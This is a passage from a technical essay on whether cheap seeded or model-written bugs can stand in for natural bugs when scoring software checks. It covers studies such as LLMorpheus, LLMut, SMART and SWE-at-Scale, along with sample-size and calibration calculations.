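| Yang, Lieret and colleagues | Mostly seeded bugs | 50,137 | $1,360, 20 hours of labour | 3¢, 1.4 seconds |

The table exaggerates some differences. The six-cent figure covers only the agent's model calls during setup, not the cost of the machines that built and tested each task. None of the figures includes the months that researchers spent writing the software. The collections of past changes contain new features and other improvements as well as bug fixes, so the price per bug is higher than the price per item.

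### Work that the price lists leave out

Automated collections skip the most laborious part of building Defects4J, trimming each fix by hand. Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014) say in *Defects4J* that real bugs are so difficult to extract and reproduce that researchers commonly use mutants or hand-planted faults instead. Their yield was high, at about 30%, partly because they started from changes that developers had already labelled as repairs, but they still lost 80 bugs when isolating the fixes.

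Trimming unrelated changes from a fix matters for scoring. If a fix also changes how the program formats its output, a postcondition might reject the old version because of the formatting and be wrongly credited with catching the bug. The median task from Badertdinov and colleagues changes 34 lines in three files, so some of these changes probably do more than one thing.

Confirming that a natural bug is really a bug requires much the same reading as checking an automated judge's verdict on a coding agent's fix. *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, hired three full-time professionals to check 946 such verdicts. They averaged one task an hour, comparing the problem report, the reference fix, the agent's fix and the logs. A second researcher rechecked 48 tasks and found one error.

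The work also has to be repeated. *Bears* (2019), which presents 251 Java bugs from 72 projects, calls for new releases of bug collections because projects, working practices and languages change. Saved environments protect a collection from changes in the original project, but Badertdinov and colleagues warn that the outside servers some tests rely on can change or disappear, and they plan periodic rebuilds. Collections of bugs made by models may go out of date even faster. A new model makes different mistakes and usually fewer of them, so the evaluator has to sample again and usually finds failures less often.

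The checks change too, so an inflation estimate from the start of 2026 may not hold for reviewers at the end of the year. Of the reviewers that Yang, He and colleagues tested, the best from February caught 47.7% of the open-source bugs, and the best from July caught 71.9%.

### How many natural bugs are enough?

An evaluator who keeps the seeded bugs for everyday use still needs natural ones to measure the inflation. If a check kills a share *s* of *n* independent natural bugs, the standard error of its score, a measure of how far chance could have moved it, is

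standard error = √(*s* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *n*)

If the score is near 0.6, getting a standard error of 0.04 takes 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.04² = 150 bugs. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.52 to 0.68. Halving the standard error to 0.02 would take 600 bugs.

Whether 150 natural bugs are enough depends on how much seeded bugs inflate the score. A study of that size will almost certainly detect an inflation of 0.17, which the nl2postcond results imply if half of that pool was seeded. An inflation of 0.08 is two standard errors, so the study would miss it about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 300 natural bugs, assuming the seeded set is large enough that its own error is negligible.

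Comparing two checks takes fewer bugs than this might suggest, because both run on the same bugs and only those on which they disagree affect the difference between their scores. If they disagree on 20% of 150 bugs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.037, so a lead of 0.10 would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

Results for bugs from the same task are correlated, because a strong postcondition tends to catch most of a function's bugs and a weak one tends to miss most of them. With *k* bugs per task and a correlation of *r*, the evaluator needs 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r* times as many bugs as if they were independent. If *r* is 0.2, five bugs per task raise the requirement from 150 to 270, and 30 per task raise it to 1,020. Yang, He and colleagues made a related correction by grouping repeated reviews of the same task when calculating standard errors.

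Collecting one bug from each of 150 tasks therefore takes the fewest samples. It also avoids duplicates, since the first failure on a task is always new and *d* equals 1. Even with a model that fails each task 2% of the time, this would take only 150 ÷ 0.02 = 7,500 samples. Collecting 30 distinct bugs per task would take 450,000.

Wrong labels can distort a score more than a small sample can. Suppose 7.5% of the supposed bugs, the share that the CRBugBench audit found invalid, are correct programs that a check rightly accepts. A true score of 0.60 would then be measured as 0.555, and the inflation would look 0.045 larger than it is. Adding more bugs with the same error rate would not correct this, so it makes sense to audit all 150, which would take one person about four weeks at an hour per bug.

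Historical bugs take more work to collect, but a set of 150 is still manageable. At the Flask rate of three and a half hours per bug, it would take one person about 520 hours, or three months. An evaluator who draws on an existing collection can avoid most of that work. Replacing all 50,137 bugs in *SWE-smith* with historical ones at the same rate would take one person about 83 years.

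## Can cheap bugs be made to behave like natural ones?

Researchers can seed bugs that look like natural ones and fail many of the same tests, but nobody has shown that a check gets the same score on both. A language model can write the bugs directly, write code for a slightly altered request, or learn from real bug fixes in reverse. Some of these bugs are harder to catch than natural ones, which would make a check's score too low. For now, an evaluator has to measure the gap by also scoring the check on a small sample of natural bugs.

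### Four meanings of "realistic"

Papers use the word "realistic" for four different properties of a planted bug:

- It looks alike: a programmer would take it for a genuine mistake.
- It is coupled: tests that expose a natural bug also kill it.
- It is as hard: tests, reviewers or repairers succeed on it about as often as on natural bugs.
- It gives the same score: the check that the evaluator is rating kills the same share of planted bugs as of natural ones.

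Inflation is a difference between two scores, so only the last property rules it out. The mutant in the 29 February example is coupled to the real bug but far easier to catch. Hardness is closer to what the evaluator needs, but a bug that is hard to repair may be easy to detect. If a check catches 70% of natural bugs and 55% of planted ones, its score on the planted bugs is 0.15 too low.

### Filling in a blank

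*LLMorpheus* (Tip, Bell and Schäfer, 2025) describes a tool for JavaScript that blanks out one piece of a program, such as a condition, a loop header or the arguments of a function call. It shows a language model the surrounding code and the missing piece, and asks for three replacements that would make the program behave differently. The model can therefore call a different function, which few mutation operators do because there are too many functions to choose from. In a time zone lookup library, the model replaced a call that removes a minus sign with one that rounds a number. The library once had a real bug because a programmer forgot to remove a minus sign.

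Tip and colleagues tested the tool on 40 historical bugs, each with a fix of at most three lines. They ran it on the corrected code near each fix, five times per bug. It reproduced the original bug exactly in 10 cases, and in another 26 it produced a mutant that failed the same tests as the bug, and sometimes others too. Standard mutation operators could not have exactly reproduced 35 of the 40 bugs, but they might have produced mutants that failed the same tests, which the researchers did not check.

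A match required only one suitable mutant, and the tool was working at the bug's known location. One mutant that imitates a real bug well has little effect on a mutation score, because the score counts every mutant equally.

In 9 of 13 JavaScript packages, the packages' own tests killed a smaller share of the LLMorpheus mutants than of the operator mutants made by StrykerJS, a standard tool. Equivalent mutants explain part of the gap. Tip and colleagues judged 20% of the surviving LLMorpheus mutants they sampled to be equivalent, against 5% for StrykerJS. In the time-zone library, 18 of the 29 surviving LLMorpheus mutants were equivalent, and removing them raises the share killed from 86.6% to 94.5%, close to the 95.7% for operator mutants. If the sampled rates hold elsewhere, removing equivalent mutants would still leave the LLMorpheus share lower in eight of the nine packages, usually by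 a smaller margin.

### A comparison on 851 human bugs

*A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger comparison, testing conventional tools against several ways of prompting a model. It uses 605 Java bugs from Defects4J and 246 from programming-contest entries. The paper's own prompt, LLMut, contains six real bugs with their corrections and an instruction to write one mutant per line of code.

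They used three measures of similarity to real bugs:

- The real-bug detection rate is the share of real bugs for which at least one mutant fails the tests that expose the bug.
- The coupling rate is the share of mutants killed by at least one test that exposes the bug.
- The Ochiai coefficient measures how far the failing tests overlap. It divides the number of tests that both the mutant and the bug fail by the square root of the product of their separate totals. If a bug fails 4 tests, a mutant fails 9, and they share 3, the coefficient is 3 ÷ √(4 × 9) = 0.5.

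PIT and Major in the table are conventional tools that apply mutation operators. The last column is the share of mutants that the developers' tests killed.

| Source of mutants | Real bugs detected | Mutants coupled | Average Ochiai | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT | 40.1% | 23.5% | 0.23 | 54.1% |
| Major | 66.9% | 38.9% | 0.36 | 52.1% |
| LLMorpheus with GPT-4o | 68.5% | 51.7% | 0.24 | 75.4% |
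| LLMut with GPT-4o | 89.9% | 50.6% | 0.56 | 73.7% |
| LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 | 91.1% | 50.8% | 0.60 | 74.9% |

In the paper's main comparison, 76.47% of real bugs were detected with language models and 44.15% with rules. The figure for rules understates how well Major, the better conventional tool, performs. Elsewhere the paper gives 41.64% for rules, an average of PIT and Major weighted by how many mutants each made. PIT made 340,728 and Major only 20,831, so the average mostly reflects PIT. The best prompts still did better than Major when every method was cut to 11,397 mutants. LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 detected 89.2% of the bugs and Major detected 68.8%.

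The advantage does not come from remembering published fixes either. The contest entries date from March to June 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. On these entries, LLMut with GPT-4o detected 85% of the bugs, and Major detected 56%.

More of the model-written mutants were also unusable. On average, 67% compiled, compared with almost 100% of the rule-based mutants; 9% were duplicates, compared with none; and 4.7% were equivalent, compared with 1.1%. An evaluator can automatically discard duplicates and mutants that don't compile, though this takes some computing, but can't do the same with equivalent mutants.

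LLMut's higher coupling rate with DeepSeek-V3 came mostly from mutants that only partly matched the real bug. Mutants that failed some of the same tests as the bug, along with other tests, made up 33.1% of LLMut's mutants and 22.4% of Major's. The share that failed exactly the same tests as the bug was only slightly higher for LLMut, at 11.2% compared with 9.6%.

Tests killed about three quarters of the model-written mutants and just over half of the operator mutants. Most of the JavaScript packages showed the opposite, so neither kind is easier to kill in general. The experiment also can't show which kind gives a score closer to the one on real bugs, because the developers' tests catch every bug in these collections. A bug was included only if a test failed on it. The comparison would need tests written by people who did not know about the bugs.

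### More mutants or better mutants?

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, tried to improve model-written mutants with a system called SMART. For each piece of code, it searches 130,000 past Java fixes for similar ones and adds them to the prompt. It also splits long functions into pieces and uses models fine-tuned on 13,760 mutants coupled to real bugs. In one case, the search found a bug in which a programmer had confused a chart's rows with its columns, and the model then wrote a mutant that counted columns instead of rows.

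On 1,991 bugs, again from Defects4J and contest entries, SMART detected 92.6%, LLMut 57.9% and LLMorpheus 32.0%. Their coupling rates barely differed, at 54.9%, 53.1% and 52.2% respectively. SMART therefore found a coupled mutant for many more bugs, but its average mutant was only slightly more likely to be coupled.

Much of the gain came from quantity. LLMut with GPT-4o produced only 14% of the mutants requested on the Defects4J bugs, and detected 30% of those bugs. In the earlier study, the same prompt and model had detected about 90% of all the bugs, but every method there mutated only code within three lines of the bug, whereas here the methods mutated whole functions. A detection rate therefore depends on how many mutants a method makes and how close they are to the bug, as well as on how realistic they are.

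The extra training may also have made the mutants too easy to catch. For all five models that received it, and on both sets of bugs, tests killed a larger share of SMART's mutants than of LLMut's. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, the share rose from 60% to 76% on Defects4J. This is probably because the training set contained only mutants that some test had killed. Training on coupled mutants teaches a model to write bugs that tests catch, but tests miss many natural bugs.

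### Altering the request

In *Intent-Based Mutation Testing*, Hamidi, Khanfir and Papadakis (2025) changed the description of a task instead of the code. They hid one word of the description at a time, used BERT, an older language model, to predict a replacement, and had GPT-3.5 write code for the altered text. One task was to sort the numbers at even positions in a list and leave the rest alone. When "even" became "odd", GPT-3.5 wrote a function that sorted the wrong positions. This method imitates a misreading of the task, which mutation operators cannot do.

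The researchers compared these mutants with those from µBERT, which replaces one piece of code at a time with a language model's prediction. For 29 short Java functions, they merged the mutants from every method and removed the redundant ones, leaving only the subsuming mutants. Tests chosen to kill every µBERT mutant missed 23% of the merged set.

The paper's introduction describes the 23% as a share of the intent-based mutants alone, but it is a share of the merged set. The tests killed every µBERT mutant by design, so all the mutants they missed came from the other methods, which supplied about 60% of the set. The tests therefore missed roughly 38% of those mutants. Tests chosen to kill the altered-request mutants missed 18% of the merged set, so neither kind of mutant can fully replace the other. The comparison did not include a tool based on fixed operators.

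This study also makes a small comparison with model bugs, which are the failures from ten GPT-3.5 attempts at each unaltered task. The published overlap counts imply 73 distinct failures, where two programs count as the same if they fail the same tests. Of these, 40 matched some altered-request mutant and 24 matched some µBERT mutant, even though µBERT had produced more distinct behaviours.

That is encouraging, but GPT-3.5 wrote both the failures and the altered-request mutants, and many alterations hardly changed the task. In one, only a digit in an example changed, yet GPT-3.5 sorted the wrong positions. Such a mutant may just be an ordinary model bug. In that case the method works partly because it samples the model many times, and a stronger model would make fewer such mistakes.

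### Running bug fixes backwards

Reversing a bug fix gives an example of how to break a correct file. *SWE-at-Scale* collected 13,407 reversed fixes from 688 Python projects and used them to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to plant bugs in code it had not seen. In a second version, SWE-at-Scale+, the model writes an instruction for changing the code, and another model carries it out but is not told that the change is meant to cause a bug. Both versions keep a change only if it breaks a test that used to pass.

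Three engineers compared planted bugs with real ones from SWE-bench Verified and chose the one they would be more likely to meet in practice. The majority chose the planted bug in 55.9% of comparisons for the first version and 61.2% for the second. If the engineers could not tell the two kinds apart, they would choose the planted bug about half the time, so at 61.2% they found the planted bugs more typical than the real ones. The rate closest to half was 51.8%, for a set of bugs that a model made by rewriting existing functions.

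The planted bugs were also harder to repair. The table shows the percentage that four models fixed, alongside the percentage for bugs that agents introduced while adding features.

| Bugs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 91.8% | 69.6% | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| Feature-adding agents | 58.6% | 37.9% | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| SWE-at-Scale | 48.5% | 31.7% | 42.2% | 44.4% |
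| SWE-at-Scale+ | 33.2% | 16.8% | 35.3% | 37.0% |

*SWE-at-Scale* presents this difficulty as a strength, and it may be one for training or testing coding agents. But it makes the planted bugs too hard for estimating how an agent would do on natural bugs. A team that used SWE-at-Scale+ in place of SWE-bench Verified would conclude that DeepSeek-V4-Flash can fix a third of human bugs, when it fixed more than nine tenths. Models remembering the public fixes for SWE-bench Verified may explain some of the difference, but the planted bugs were also harder than the bugs that agents introduced while adding features, and those have no public fixes.

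These figures measure repair. Nobody has measured whether reviewers, new tests or postconditions catch the planted bugs less often, and the projects' existing tests catch all of them by construction. The method does use far fewer tokens, about 17,000 for each planted bug compared with 2.3 million for the feature-adding agents.

### Difficulty as a setting

How hard a planted bug is to catch depends partly on what the model is shown when it writes the bug. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) had several models write mutants for short Python problems. It reports that models not shown the problems' basic tests wrote many trivial faults that those tests caught, while models shown the tests got more mutants past them. Showing a model the tests is not enough if it has no reason to evade them. When Wang, Chen and colleagues added tests to a prompt that did not ask for mutants that would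 survive, the share of mutants killed rose slightly for GPT-4o and fell slightly for DeepSeek-V3.

An evaluator could use this to match planted bugs to a natural sample, by keeping a mix with the same spread of difficulty on the scale that Hamidi and colleagues used for model bugs. But mutants written to evade a particular test suite aren't a fair test of that suite, because they were included only if it missed them. The evaluator also still needs the natural sample to know what difficulty to aim for.

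Unlike all the model-written kinds, operator mutants are independent of any model under test, which is why *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) uses them. If the same model writes both the tests and the mutants, its tests may do unusually well or badly on those mutants, and the size of that effect is unknown.

The table shows the evidence for each method. None of the studies tested whether a check scores the same on planted and natural bugs.

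| Method | Looks alike | Coupled | As hard | Natural bugs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMorpheus | Exact copies of 10 of 40 bugs | Same failing tests for 26 more | Not measured | Historical |
| LLMut | Not measured | Up to 91% of bugs detected | Not measured | Historical, including contest entries |
| SMART | Not measured | 93% of bugs detected | Not measured | Historical, including contest entries |
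| Altered requests | Not measured | 40 of 73 failures matched | Not measured | Model bugs from GPT-3.5 |
| SWE-at-Scale | Preferred to real bugs in 56% and 61% of comparisons | Not measured | Harder to repair | Historical bugs and model bugs |

### Calibrating a score on cheap bugs

Planted bugs do not need to behave exactly like natural ones if the difference is known. An evaluator can calibrate by scoring a check on a large set of planted bugs and a small sample of natural ones, then using the difference between the two scores to interpret the score on the planted bugs.

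Suppose a team wants to rate the postconditions that a tool writes for 2,000 functions. It plants ten bugs in each function, and the postconditions catch 86% of the 20,000. The team then collects one natural bug from each of 150 randomly chosen functions, a sample size that follows from the error calculation in the previous section. To measure the gap in catch rates between natural and planted bugs, it compares each natural bug with one planted bug chosen at random from the same function.

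| | Natural bug killed | Natural bug missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug killed | 96 | 30 | 126 |
| Planted bug missed | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Total | 105 | 45 | 150 |

The postconditions killed 126 of the planted bugs (0.84) and 105 of the natural ones (0.70), so the gap is 0.14. Its standard error depends on the 39 functions where the two results differ:

standard error = √(30 + 9 − (30 − 9)² ÷ 150) ÷ 150 ≈ 0.04

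The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 0.06 to 0.22. Subtracting the gap from the full-set score gives an estimate of 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72 for natural bugs, with an interval of 0.64 to 0.80. The team should publish 0.86 on planted bugs, 0.70 on the natural sample, and the gap with its interval. Readers can then see that the estimate is based on 150 bugs, however many the team planted.

The calibrated estimate is no more precise than the natural sample alone, which gives 0.70 with an interval from 0.63 to 0.77. The adjustment corrects for the sampled functions being, by chance, slightly harder than average (0.84 against 0.86 on planted bugs). Averaging all ten planted bugs in each sampled function would make the estimated gap between planted and natural bugs a little more precise. The large set is more useful for detecting changes between versions of the tool that are too small to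 detect with 150 bugs.

A gap measured on one check may not apply to another. Suppose a new version of the tool scores 0.92 on the planted bugs. Subtracting the old gap predicts 0.78 on natural bugs. But the old version missed 30% of natural bugs and 16% of planted ones, almost twice as many. If that ratio held, the new version would miss 15% of natural bugs and score 0.85. Both predictions are reasonable, so the team should run the new version on the same 150 natural bugs, which takes almost no extra work once it has collected them. The sample stays useful only while nobody uses those bugs to improve the tool.

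Calibration can also help to choose among the methods in this section. The team could plant bugs with LLMorpheus, SMART and ordinary operators, score several checks on each set, and keep the method whose scores come closest to those on natural bugs. It should then measure the gap for the chosen method on fresh natural bugs, because the closest match is usually partly due to luck. The natural bugs also have to be the kind that the score is meant to cover. A gap measured on human mistakes in Defects4J is weak evidence about a tool that will check code from a 2026 language model.
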